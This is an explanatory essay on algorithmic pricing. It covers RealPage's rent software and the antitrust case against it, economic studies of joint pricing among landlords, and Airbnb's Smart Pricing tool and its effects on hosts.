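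According to the complaint, property managers review a recommended rent for each type of apartment every morning by 9:30. They can accept many recommendations at once, but have to reject them one at a time. They must write a reason for each rejection, even if they only want to keep yesterday's rent. RealPage tells them the reason should be something the software can't account for, such as renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price, so wanting to help a particular applicant would presumably not qualify.

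The reason then goes to a pricing adviser. Most advisers work for RealPage, though some landlords employ their own, who must complete a RealPage course and pass an exam. If the adviser disagrees with the property manager, the dispute goes to the regional manager, who is usually the property manager's boss. One client told RealPage that it valued this system for stopping property managers from acting on their emotions.

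In the nine European hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, the effort of working out a different price was enough to discourage many overrides. An apartment manager who disagrees with RealPage's software also has to write an explanation and may have to defend it to a superior. A manager might therefore care a lot about an empty apartment and still accept a rent that is $20 too high.

Another feature, auto-accept, puts recommendations into effect without review if they fall within set limits. By default, these are 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $1,500 could rise to $1,620 in a week without a manager approving it. The landlord can change the limits or turn the feature off. But the government alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to get clients to widen the limits over time, with the eventual aim of having them accept every recommendation. If a client didn't want auto-accept,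 the adviser was to suggest turning it on with a limit of 0%, which accepts no changes. The adviser would then only have to persuade the client to raise the limit.

Camden used a similar arrangement in its 2005 pilot. It limited daily rent changes to a set percentage, and an employee called the "central pricing authority" checked any change beyond that limit. So landlords gave up some daily control from the beginning, and at least one chose the limits itself.

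The complaint also alleges that clients who use RealPage's advisers agree to change their leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth. An agent who earns a fixed amount for each lease would rather sign a tenant today at $1,500 than wait two weeks for one at $1,560. A commission that depends on revenue gives the agent a reason to wait.

These clients allegedly also agree to use revenue growth, instead of occupancy, as the official measure of the software's performance. This doesn't oblige them to judge the whole company by revenue. But if vacancies increase while revenue grows, the software has succeeded by the agreed measure, and anyone who thinks the vacancies are a problem will have to argue for a different measure.

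#### Who controls the occupancy target

RealPage maintains that each client configures the software to suit its own strategy. Some clients set lower rents to keep a building full, and others accept more vacancies in return for higher rents. The company distinguishes "revenue optimization" from "rent maximization", since an apartment priced too high to rent earns nothing. It also points out that clients can ignore any recommendation. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, many landlords voluntarily capped their rents although demand had surged. Some may have wanted to help people who had lost their homes, and others may have feared bad publicity. Either way, they had not handed every decision to the software.

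The Department of Justice accepts that clients set the software's target number of leases through a figure called "sustainable capacity", but alleges that a feature called "revenue protection" can lower that target. If the software predicts too little demand to reach the target, it aims for fewer leases and recommends the rent that would earn the most from them. This can happen because the software never recommends a rent below an estimate of the lowest that competing buildings charge, so a landlord who would have to charge less to fill a building is advised to fill less of it. According to the complaint, clients can't turn revenue protection off.

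In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill during the busy summer season complained to RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because the model wasn't cutting rents dramatically. RealPage explained that leasing fewer apartments at higher rents would bring in more revenue. This landlord evidently still cared about occupancy, or at least didn't believe the forecast.

The target can also act as a maximum. The government alleges that once a landlord has let its target number of apartments of one type, the software treats that type as sold out, even if some are empty, and recommends the highest rent that competitors charge. If a landlord enters 95% as the lowest occupancy it will accept, the software would make the last 5% of its apartments hard to let.

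Another alleged feature seems to work against the landlord's own income. If the rent that the software calculates as best for today would bring in less revenue than yesterday's, it recommends the recent average rent instead. A landlord who follows this advice gives up some revenue to keep the rent from falling. If the allegation is correct, the software was not always optimizing for the objective its clients thought they had bought.

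### How often landlords accepted the recommendations

Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that clients adopted as many as 90% of recommendations. RealPage says acceptance rates of about 80% to 95% are common and expected, and warns that a client who accepts every recommendation may be using the software badly. But the complaint reports that the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40% to 50%.

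Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of acceptance. The lower figure uses an internal RealPage definition, which counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent is within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The figures also cover different groups. "As many as 90%" could describe the most compliant clients, while the government's average includes all landlords.

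None of these measures shows clearly how much influence the software had. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 and the software recommends $1,560. A manager who charges $1,540 has made two-thirds of the recommended increase, but counts as rejecting it under the 1% definition. A manager who ignores the recommendation and keeps the rent at $1,500 is only 3.8% below it, and so counts among the 85% who stayed within 5%, even though the software had no effect.

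But small acceptances can add up, because each one changes the rent from which the next adjustment starts. The software also adjusts individual apartments' rents after the manager decides, for example to prevent too many leases from expiring at once. The government alleges that this happens even if the manager rejects every recommendation.

As with the hotel managers, it would be more useful to know whether the overrides mostly lowered prices or raised them. At a meeting of RealPage clients in May 2021, one landlord's representative said that the software was too slow at about a third of the properties they managed, and that they were charging more than it recommended. This is one person in a booming market, but a manager who overrides the software to charge more is not doing so to keep apartments full.

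### Which reading fits

A correction in their methods, rather than a change in their goals, explains much of why the owners of these companies accepted empty apartments. Camden was already reporting its net operating income to investors every quarter, and Winn's executives changed their policy after seeing that they could earn more. Both companies could have wanted income all along and been wrong about how many vacancies it required.

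Landlords' old belief in keeping buildings nearly full may itself have been a displaced goal of the kind Merton described. David Neithercut, the chief executive of Equity Residential, said that his staff wouldn't have had the courage to raise rents as much as the software did, "given the way we'd trained them to think about pricing".

Landlords also replaced a proxy, though not all to the same extent. Donald Davidoff of Archstone said in 2008 that rent growth and occupancy were now "co-equals", so his company still watched occupancy. But it had dropped two traditional measures from its financial reports, both based on what a building would earn if it were full and every tenant paid the market rent. The software quoted a different price for each length of lease, so there was no longer a single market rent to base them on. This is a fairly good example of Winner's reverse adaptation, since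 the company dropped measures that assumed a full building partly because they didn't suit the new way of pricing.

Landlords have continued to use the new measure, revenue growth, to guide decisions in weaker markets. RealPage's *Revenue Management in Soft or Down Markets* (2026), a case study of the American Southwest after many new buildings had opened there, suggests that a landlord's goal in such a market may be to limit the fall in revenue. Revenue growth does not show the cost of replacing tenants, but a landlord can count that separately, as Camden did. It also does not show what moving costs the tenants. Occupancy never measured that well either, because a building can stay full while all its tenants are replaced.

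The change in who set rents is the best documented of the four. Staff in the buildings used to set them, and some were influenced by applicants' circumstances or their own dislike of empty apartments. Central pricing staff, RealPage's advisers and the software took over much of that work. Roper, the RealPage developer, had complained about agents' empathy, so the loss of their influence was intentional. That loss could have lowered occupancy even if no agent's or owner's values changed.

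There is less evidence that landlords' goals changed. In 2008, Multifamily Executive advised them to "think of turnover as a good thing" because it let them find tenants who would pay more. An earlier generation of landlords, who prized full buildings, would have found this advice strange. But Camden's public statements from 2005 and 2006, which say plenty about rents and income, give no sign that the company had ever knowingly given up income to keep people in their homes.

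## What rents, vacancies and lawsuits show about landlords' aims

If a landlord buys pricing software and then leaves more apartments empty, the cause may be a trend affecting every landlord in town. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested for this by comparing the software's users with similar landlords in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They found that users had slightly higher vacancy rates than non-users in good times, but not in the worst of a recession. They also raise the possibility that the software led landlords to set rents as if they were one company, even if none had changed its aims.

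### Users and non-users

Calder-Wang, of the Wharton School, and Kim, of Boston College, used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used the software. They then matched those companies to yearly records of asking rents and occupancy in about 37,000 buildings. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments had the software, and the twenty largest management companies all used it. Wharton's Zell Lurie Real Estate Center supported the research.

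In the raw figures, users' buildings were 91.6% full and other buildings 93.6%. But users' buildings were also newer and more luxurious, which could explain some of the gap. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore measured how rents and occupancy changed after a landlord adopted the software, compared with buildings in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range. Their preferred method gives these effects:

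| Year | Effect on asking rent | Effect on occupancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9% | +0.3 |
| 2009 | −3.7% | +0.4 |
| 2010 | −0.7% | −0.2 |
| 2014 | +1.8% | −0.6 |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 |
| 2016 | +2.5% | −0.6 |

The rent cut in 2009 is clear, but the gains in occupancy in 2008 and 2009 are small enough to be due to chance. A simpler method gives a more reliable gain of about 0.3 points in 2009. Another method, meant to account for landlords choosing whether to buy the software, gives a small fall in occupancy that could also be due to chance. The evidence for higher rents and lower occupancy from 2014 to 2016 is much stronger.

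Landlords using the software cut rents by nearly 4% in 2009, which they would have had no reason to do if they had come to like empty apartments. They seem to have charged the rents they expected to earn the most, whether those rents filled apartments or emptied them. A landlord with no preference about occupancy itself would do the same.

But a landlord who cared a lot about full buildings might too. By the 2015 estimates, a landlord with 93 tenants each paying $1,500 a month would gain about $3,800 a month for each additional empty apartment, so even one who cared that much should have accepted the change.

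The effect on occupancy is also much smaller than the drop from 97% or 98% to 95% that RealPage's chief executive described in 2017. His example may have been unusual, or non-users' occupancy may have fallen too. The study could also understate the effect. Its records list each building's manager only as of 2019, so it may count some buildings as users before they had the software.

The 2009 figures are odd if landlords wanted only revenue. Rents 3.7% lower and occupancy only 0.4 points higher would have reduced users' revenue by over 3%. One possible explanation is that asking rents don't include discounts such as a free month. The Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that RealPage told clients to eliminate these discounts. A free month takes 8.3% off the cost of a year's lease without changing the asking rent, so a non-user who offered one could have charged less overall than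 a user whose asking rent was 3.7% lower.

The complaint also alleges that RealPage's software resists rent cuts when demand is weak, which fits poorly with the 2009 results. But more of the apartments in the study that year used Lease Rent Options, then a competitor's program, than RealPage's YieldStar. RealPage has also changed its software since. Its current clients may be slower to cut rents in a recession than users were in 2009.

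#### Did non-users charge too little?

Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated non-users' markups, the gap between the rent and the cost of letting one more apartment. These markups were about 49% above the most profitable level in 2009 to 2011, then 21% below it in 2012 to 2015 and 29% below it in 2016 to 2019.

Slow reactions to the market could explain errors in both directions, though eight years is a long time for landlords to keep reacting slowly. Calder-Wang and Kim mention another possible reason for low rents, the rule of thumb that a landlord should "keep the building full". Rents and occupancy can't show whether non-users followed this rule because they thought it was profitable or because they wanted people to live in their buildings.

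### How landlords could act together without meaning to

Public debate often merges two claims about this software, that it changed what each landlord wanted and that it led landlords to act together. Either could be true without the other. For example, a landlord with no competitors could stop caring about keeping its buildings full, and landlords who had only ever wanted income could start setting rents as a group.

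Suppose two landlords in a town own identical buildings with 100 apartments each. The table shows how many tenants one landlord gets and how much rent it collects a month, depending on what both charge.

| | Neighbor charges $1,500 | Neighbor charges $1,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord charges $1,500 | 97 tenants, $145,500 | 100 tenants, $150,000 |
| Landlord charges $1,560 | 90 tenants, $140,400 | 95 tenants, $148,200 |

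Each landlord earns more by charging $1,500 than $1,560, whatever the neighbor charges. If they decide separately, both should charge $1,500 and collect $145,500 each. If both charge $1,560, each collects $148,200.

Now suppose that both landlords use the same software, which has always raised their rents on the same day. Its records show that a building loses two tenants when the rent rises by $60. A landlord who raised the rent alone would lose seven, but the software has no record of this because neither landlord has ever done it. It therefore recommends $1,560 to both. Each building ends up with 95 tenants, as the software forecast, and each landlord concludes that the old rent was too low. Neither has agreed to anything or changed its aims, and neither knows that it could earn $1,800 more by going back to $1,500 while its neighbor stayed at $1,560.

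When an accurate forecast leads an owner to go from 97 tenants to 95, that forecast may hold only while neighboring owners use the same software. From the owner's point of view, the change corrects the method for pursuing the same goal, but it is closer to a change of decision-maker for the two buildings together, because one program now sets both rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim list this kind of mistake among several ways that joint pricing could arise. Programs that learn by trial and error might drift toward high prices, or a program might treat each landlord as a monopolist and ignore competitors. Someone might also have programmed the software to maximize joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and couldn't tell which explanation, if any, was right.

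The software company's incentives don't settle the question either. The economist Joseph Harrington argues that such a company should recommend competitive prices, because high ones would deter potential clients. But Calder-Wang and Kim reply that joint pricing becomes more profitable as more landlords join, which could help the company keep its clients.

Some landlords did think about rents beyond their own buildings. The Department of Justice quotes one whose "very first goal" was to avoid making rents in any local market fall sharply. Another told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar and had brought its competitors' rents up too. A RealPage executive called this a "great case study". These landlords may have wanted high rents nearby only because they helped their own income, but they had some idea of what the software did to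 the market.

### The evidence for joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim found that the software's effect depended on whether a landlord's neighbors used it too. For each additional ten percentage points of a neighborhood's apartments that used the same program, users' rents were 0.4% to 0.7% higher and their occupancy was 0.4 to 0.6 points lower. The share that used the other main program made no clear difference. If the software only changed what each landlord wanted, we would expect little such dependence on neighbors.

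Faster reactions to demand can't easily explain this pattern. In a boom, slow landlords charge too little and attract tenants from other landlords. If more landlords react quickly, fewer tenants go to the slow ones, so quick landlords should have higher rents and fuller buildings. But Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that users' costs might have been higher in neighborhoods where the software was popular, which could raise rents and reduce occupancy without any coordination.

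They therefore ran a more demanding test on ten cities:

1. They estimated how renters choose between apartments, and so how many tenants a building would lose, and to which competitors, if it raised its rent.
2. From this they calculated the markup that landlords would charge if each maximized its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same program maximized their total profit.
3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent, which gave the cost per apartment that each theory implied.
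4. They checked which theory's costs were less related to things that should affect competition but not costs, such as how similar the competing buildings were.

The theory of joint profit fit better for users of each of the two main programs between 2009 and 2017. The test found no clear sign that users of one program coordinated with users of the other. This is what one would expect if sharing a program caused the joint pricing, but failing to detect coordination is weaker evidence than showing that there was none.

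#### A small effect on each rent

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of about $25 a month to users' rents in 2019, when those in the ten cities averaged about $1,800. A simplified calculation shows why the increase was so small. If a building loses e percent of its tenants for each 1% increase in rent, its most profitable rent is

cost × e / (e − 1).

In the ten cities, e was about 3 for a typical building. With a cost of $1,000 per apartment, the best rent is $1,500.

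A landlord who cared about the profits of everyone using the same program would mind losing a tenant slightly less, because the tenant might move to another building that used it. But about 79% of renters who left a building in the study moved to housing outside the study. If a sixth of the others chose a building with the same program, only 3.5% of lost tenants stayed within the group. This reduces e from 3 to about 2.9 and raises the best rent to about $1,528. Landlords who acted as one would have charged only slightly more, because they still had so many competitors.

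RealPage bought Lease Rent Options in 2017, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the increase would have been larger, at $53 a month, if all the combined company's clients had priced jointly. They gave $53 as their main figure in a presentation in February 2026, but they treat it as hypothetical in their paper from the same month. The two programs stayed separate for at least two years after the purchase, and the test for that period could not clearly distinguish full coordination from competition.

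RealPage's programs covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. At $25 a month each, the rent increases total about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's figure is about $1.5 billion. Neither figure includes increases by landlords without the software, who may charge more when their competitors do.

### Other estimates and explanations

In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate. It calculated that coordination cost renters in buildings with RealPage's software an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. In six large metropolitan areas, it put the cost at more than $100 a month.

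The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work, and estimated what that would cost, so its estimate is not independent evidence of coordination. It used average rents and software use for whole metropolitan areas instead of figures for each building, and described its results as a guide to the size of the problem. The administration was suing RealPage at the time, though the council did its analysis separately from the lawsuit.

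#### Sharing information

Landlords might also charge more because the software tells them more about demand. Suppose two landlords each have a busy week, but neither can tell whether the whole town is busy or its own building just got lucky. Each might hesitate to raise its rent. If the software reveals that both were busy, both might raise their rents, even though each is thinking only of its own income.

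*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion. The method would calculate the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords shared information but still competed. If no plausible cost could explain them, something more than information must have raised rents. The draft's abstract doesn't give a conclusion. Calder-Wang and Kim are two of its four authors, so they evidently don't think their earlier test settled why rents rose.

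#### The value of waiting

In a PYMNTS article, the economist Luke Froeb and his coauthors Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol argue that an empty apartment has option value, because a landlord who doesn't let it today keeps the chance to let it for more later. This explanation requires neither coordination nor a change in aims.

Suppose a landlord can let an apartment today for $1,500 a month. If it waits a month, there is an even chance that demand will be strong enough to get $1,800, and otherwise it will still get $1,500. Over 13 months, letting today brings in $19,500, assuming the apartment stays let at the same rent. Waiting brings in an average of $19,800, from twelve months at an average of $1,650. The landlord should therefore wait, although half the time it will lose a month's rent and still get only $1,500 a month afterward.

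Calder-Wang and Kim's model leaves out this kind of planning. They think it matters less for apartments than for flights or hotel rooms, because a day without a tenant is a small part of a year's lease. But their estimates give some reason to think it matters for apartments too. If landlords compete and e is about 3, the cost of letting a $1,500 apartment must be about $1,000 a month, which seems too much for repairs and cleaning. The lost chance to let the apartment for more could explain part of the difference.

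Option value could also complicate their neighborhood comparison, because it affects rents as a higher cost would. It is less clear why option value would be higher where more of a landlord's neighbors use the same program, unless their data helps the software predict demand. Froeb and his coauthors also argue that landlords gain less from coordinating when capacity is fixed, and that this could explain why the $25 estimate is so small.

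### Settlements and bans

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. It would last seven years, though the government could end it after four, and an outside monitor would oversee RealPage for at least three years. A judge had to approve the settlement after a 60-day public comment period, but RealPage agreed to follow its terms in the meantime. Calder-Wang and Kim still listed it as proposed in February 2026.

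Most of the terms the Department of Justice describes are about coordination. RealPage generally can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it trains its models on must be at least a year old and not come from active leases. It can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make the recommendations hard to reject. If it limits how far a rent can go above or below competitors' rents, the limits have to be the same in both directions, and the landlord has to choose them.

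One term of the settlement affects occupancy more directly by barring RealPage from artificially reducing the number of apartments that its software tries to let, as the government says the company did when demand was weak. A landlord that wants its building 97% full should therefore get recommendations meant to achieve that, though it is free to choose 93% instead. The settlement doesn't require landlords to value full buildings, and they can still use software to maximize revenue.

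RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department didn't end the states' lawsuits. RealPage argued that the settlement left nothing to decide in those suits, and the states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In related cases, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, because renters had already made their own deals (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

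Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a federal court had approved those deals, worth nearly $360 million, by early November 2026. If joint pricing did cost renters $1.26 billion a year, the deals would repay about three and a half months of that cost. Some landlords also settled with governments. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* describes one such agreement, with a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone. None of these settlements shows what a landlord wanted, since a company might settle because it did what the government alleged or because a trial would cost more.

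Several governments have also restricted the software. San Francisco's 2024 law bans programs that use competitors' private data to set rents, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis have passed similar bans. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban landlords from using software to coordinate rents. These laws, like the federal settlement, target coordination, and landlords can still use software that works only from their own records.

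### Have landlords gone back to fuller buildings?

There seems to be no published evidence on whether landlords returned to their old occupancy targets after these restrictions. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, several years before the first ban. About 96.5% of RealPage's clients renewed in 2019, so few landlords had given up the software voluntarily by then.

Ending coordination probably wouldn't restore occupancy of 97% or 98% by itself. In a neighborhood where a sixth of the apartments used YieldStar, the Calder-Wang and Kim estimates imply that its users' occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower than if none of their neighbors had used it. A landlord with 95% occupancy might therefore rise to nearly 96% if coordination ended. If occupancy returned to 97%, building staff might have regained control over rents, or the owner might never have liked the vacancies.

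Occupancy alone would be hard to interpret because it also falls when developers open many new buildings. A better test would compare a large landlord's buildings in a city with a ban to its buildings in similar cities without one. The same owners and executives would run them all, so a difference in occupancy that appeared after the ban would more likely come from the software than from the owners' aims. The landlord's internal targets and its leasing agents' commissions would show whether it had also gone back to rewarding staff for filling apartments.

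## Airbnb hosts and a pricing tool built by the platform

Landlords paid RealPage for its software and could stop paying if it didn't suit them. Airbnb, a website where people rent out homes or spare rooms by the night, gives hosts its pricing tool, Smart Pricing, for free. Hosts decide what to charge, and Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking. Both gain when guests spend more, but only the host has to do the work of each stay, such as washing the sheets.

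### How Smart Pricing suggests a price

Carla Pellicano, who led Airbnb's pricing team, recalls in *Launch Lessons with Carla Pellicano* that hosts complained of too few bookings. Airbnb thought their prices were the problem, but the hosts didn't. In June 2015 it introduced Price Tips, which showed hosts how likely each night was to be booked and suggested a price. Smart Pricing followed in November. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), both tools used the same model, but Smart Pricing applied the suggestions automatically, within limits the host chose.

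Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing*, describe how the model worked at Airbnb:

1. It estimates the probability that a guest will book a particular home on a particular night, using such things as its price, location and reviews, the season, and the number of days left.
2. It raises or lowers the host's current price according to that probability and other signs of demand.
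3. It adjusts the result for special events and the host's goals.

A simplified version of the second step is

suggested price = P × [1 + a(q − b)],

where P is the host's current price, q is the probability of a booking, b is the probability at which the software leaves the price alone, and a is how strongly it reacts. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, a host who charges $150 and has a 40% chance of a booking gets a suggestion of $135. The software then charges that, unless it is below the host's minimum.

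Airbnb's engineers first tried to calculate the price that would bring in the most revenue. But they couldn't estimate demand for one home on one night accurately enough, and in tests these prices often failed to maximize hosts' revenue. So they trained the model on past nights instead. For a night listed at $150, they considered a suggestion good if it was $150 or somewhat more when a guest had booked, or $150 or somewhat less when nobody had.

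They judged the suggestions by two measures. One was the share of unbooked nights for which the model suggested a lower price than the host had asked. The other was booking regret, which is how far the suggestions fell below the prices guests had paid. If a guest paid $150 and the model suggested $135, the regret for that night was 10%. Pellicano says her team tried to reduce regret with every new version, partly because hosts would ignore a tool that seemed to serve Airbnb's goals instead of theirs.

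Booking regret protects hosts from a tool that would fill their homes at any price. But the other measure assumes that a lower price might have been better for every unbooked night, and neither measure includes the host's costs of having a guest.

### What a guest costs the host

In Huang's *Tweaking the pricing algorithm* (2021), a host can rent out a room for three nights a week at $150 or two nights at $200. Suppose each night is a separate stay that costs the host $60 in cleaning, wear and effort beyond what any cleaning fee covers. Airbnb keeps 15.5% of the price.

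| One week | Three stays at $150 | Two stays at $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests pay | $450.00 | $400.00 |
| Airbnb's fee | $69.75 | $62.00 |
| Host's costs | $180.00 | $120.00 |
| Host's profit | $200.25 | $218.00 |

Airbnb earns $7.75 more at the lower price, and the host earns $17.75 more at the higher one. The lower price is better for the host only if a stay costs the host less than $42.25.

The owner of the hypothetical apartment building valued each filled home at v dollars beyond its rent. For this host, v is −$60, so software that maximizes revenue brings in too many guests rather than too few.

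Airbnb's interest also depends on where the third guest comes from. Airbnb gains if the guest would otherwise have gone to a hotel. But if the guest would have paid $150 for the apartment next door, the two hosts' combined revenue falls from $550 to $450 and Airbnb loses $15.50 in fees, so it would prefer the first host to keep charging $200. Airbnb's fee therefore gives it a reason to want lower prices when hosts compete with hotels, and higher prices when they compete with each other. The Sling's *The Antitrust Case Against Airbnb* likens Smart Pricing to RealPage's software because competing sellers share one algorithm.

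### Hosts who adopted the tool

In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), Zhang, Mehta and colleagues used the introduction of Smart Pricing as a natural experiment, with data on just over 9,000 properties in seven large American cities. They found that adopters' average nightly rate fell by 5.7%, while their average daily revenue rose by 8.6%.

Those figures imply about 15% more nights with guests. For a host who had been charging $150, each additional night would have added about $85 in revenue before Airbnb's fee. The average adopter therefore probably made more profit as well as more revenue, unless hosting an additional night cost nearly that much. But these hosts had chosen the tool and could set a minimum price, so the result may not apply to hosts who turned it down.

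The benefits also differed by race, which the researchers inferred from hosts' profile photos. Before Smart Pricing, Black and white hosts charged similar prices for comparable homes, but Black hosts had 20% fewer bookings and earned $12.16 less a day. According to Rotman Insights Hub, adopting the tool raised Black hosts' earnings by $13.92 a night and white hosts' by $5.22, which closed 71% of the gap. The tool cut both groups' prices by similar amounts, but Black hosts gained more bookings from the cuts.

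However, Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, so the gap among all hosts grew. Mehta, in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?*, adds that adoption was lowest among Black hosts in the top quarter by socioeconomic status, the only Black hosts with nothing to gain from it. Those hosts may have judged the tool correctly, but many Black hosts in the other three quarters seem to have passed up money.

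### If every host had to use it

Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, studied 18,054 listings in San Francisco and found that most hosts hardly varied their prices. Ten of 25 listings picked at random had the same price every night. He estimates that only about 15% of listings had prices as flexible as an algorithm's. About 35% belonged to hosts who could have varied their prices as the date approached but found it too much work, and the rest belonged to hosts who found pricing too hard. When Airbnb let hosts set an automatic last-minute discount in 2019, most didn't adopt one.

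Software could correct a lot in hosts' pricing, but Huang also estimates that a night's hosting cost $38 at the median and $60 on average. He simulated software setting every host's price to maximize revenue, and compared this with a design in which each host chose a base price and the software adjusted it up or down each night.

| | Hosts set prices | Software sets prices | Software varies the host's base price |
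|---|---|---|---|
| Median price in the last month before a stay | $134 | $99 | $118 |
| Median occupancy | 73% | 90% | 79% |
| Median host's profit per quarter | $2,350 | $2,160 | $2,420 |
| Platform's revenue | $2.36 million | $2.40 million | $2.42 million |

With software setting all the prices, 56% of hosts were worse off than before, and 8% would have lost money and left. Letting hosts choose a base price was better for the median host and slightly better for Airbnb. If that is right, Airbnb loses nothing by letting hosts judge their own hosting costs.

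However, the simulated software maximizes revenue exactly, which Airbnb's engineers had stopped trying to do. Huang also infers hosts' costs from the prices they chose, so a host who charged more out of pride or because they misjudged demand might appear to have high costs.

Huang describes an experiment by Filippas and colleagues that gives more direct evidence. A platform where people rent out their cars took over pricing for a random group of owners. Prices fell, the cars were rented more of the time, and as many as 30% of the owners left. Some may have left because they resented the takeover, even if they would have made money. The platform later adopted central pricing for everyone but let owners adjust prices somewhat.

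### Minimum prices and empty nights

Pellicano says 40% of hosts soon turned on Smart Pricing. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) put the share at 16.7%. It had no direct data on who used the tool, so it counted hosts as users if they had low-priced listings and changed their prices daily. Airbnb told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years.

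But hosts can turn on Smart Pricing without accepting its objective. In *How Smart Pricing Works*, Lizzie, an Airbnb community manager, told hosts that the tool's goal was to "increase your chance of getting booked", which is different from increasing their profit. A host in California replied that she had it on but had set each minimum at her asking price, because she would rather leave her homes empty than accept its rates. A host in Jamaica set his minimum at or slightly below his normal price and got bookings for more than he used to charge. He was also glad that Airbnb had stopped reminding him to turn the tool on. Minimums like these leave the tool, which usually lowers prices, little room to do anything except raise them.

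Other hosts objected to the guests they thought low prices would bring. One in Nevada expected groups of young people who would damage her house. One in Seattle said the most annoying guests she ever had were a couple who paid her lowest price. If these hosts are right, a lower price increases both the number of stays and the trouble each one causes. However, forums attract people with complaints, and Pellicano isn't sure that cheap stays bring worse guests. She also thinks some hosts take a low suggested price as a judgment on their home.

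A minimum price protects a host's profit only roughly. It rules out the cheapest bookings, but on busier nights the software still doesn't account for the cost of a guest. Pellicano's team worried that hosts with low minimums would burn out from too many bookings at that price. Airbnb also warns in *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023) that a host's discounts and promotions can take the price below the minimum.

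Hosts can also pay for another company's software, which Gong's *Airbnb Smart Pricing* (2026) suggests for people who manage several homes or advertise on several websites. TravelNest's *How to enable and optimise Smart Pricing* describes a rival tool with the same name, which asks the owner for a base price, as in Huang's design. TravelNest's advertising claims up to 60% more revenue. A host who switches may still get a tool with much the same objective, because the makers of such software usually charge about 1% of revenue, according to Huang, and don't clean the homes either. TravelNest's *Keeping your pricing competitive with Smart Pricing* encourages owners to reconsider their minimum prices and gives the example of a £110 minimum at which only 35% of nights were competitive. Huang found little sign that most San Francisco hosts used any such software.

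Airbnb hosts could resist the pricing tool more easily than the people who set rents for large landlords. A host who accepts a low-priced booking has to clean up after the guests, while Camden's chief executive saw the cost of turnover as a figure in the accounts. Hosts don't have to explain a rejected price to a regional manager, and nobody pays them a commission for revenue growth. They can set one minimum price for every night, whereas the European hotel managers had to work out a new price each time they disagreed with the software. A host can also leave the platform. People seem more likely to keep their own goals when they have to deal with consequences that the software doesn't account for and can easily refuse its advice.

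But some resistance comes from mistaken beliefs. Pellicano notes that hosts who look up competitors' prices for a given night see only the homes still available, which may be the overpriced ones. In *Supplier Scale, Competition, and Consumer Experience in Platforms*, Luo, Forman and Rahman (2026) studied what happened after Airbnb limited hosts in New York and San Francisco to one entire home each. With less competition, Black hosts charged more than other hosts did and gained less revenue. The researchers think this was partly because these hosts used pricing tools less and misread the market. To tell a mistake from a preference, Airbnb could show hosts what their empty nights would probably have earned at the suggested price. If a host believed the figures and still wanted the nights off, that would be a preference.

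### Changes in 2025 and 2026

*Airbnb's October 2025 Host Upgrades* (Wahi, 2025) reports that Airbnb improved its price tips for the year ahead and gave hosts dashboards comparing their earnings with the previous year's. Airbnb also notifies hosts of pricing suggestions, according to its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). An earnings dashboard is the kind of clear score that Nguyen worries about, since it presumably doesn't count the hours a host spends cleaning.

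Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, announced a new AI pricing model in August 2026. It will use hotel prices, local events and how far ahead guests book, and hosts will be able to accept its recommendations with one tap. *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* (Wahi, 2026) quotes Airbnb's Ellie Mertz as saying that "in many cases" the company encourages hosts to lower their prices, and in some cases tries to stop them charging too little. Wahi writes for a site owned by PriceLabs, which sells a competing tool, but the quotation comes from Airbnb. Mertz also said that the single 15.5% fee puts some downward pressure on prices. About half of listings had moved to that fee by then, and Airbnb expected to move the rest by the end of the year, according to Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Q2 2026* (2026).

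Better forecasts could bring the tool closer to the one Huang simulated. Ye and colleagues said they might return to maximizing revenue directly once they could estimate demand more accurately. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Airbnb measures guests' price sensitivity to improve its pricing tools.

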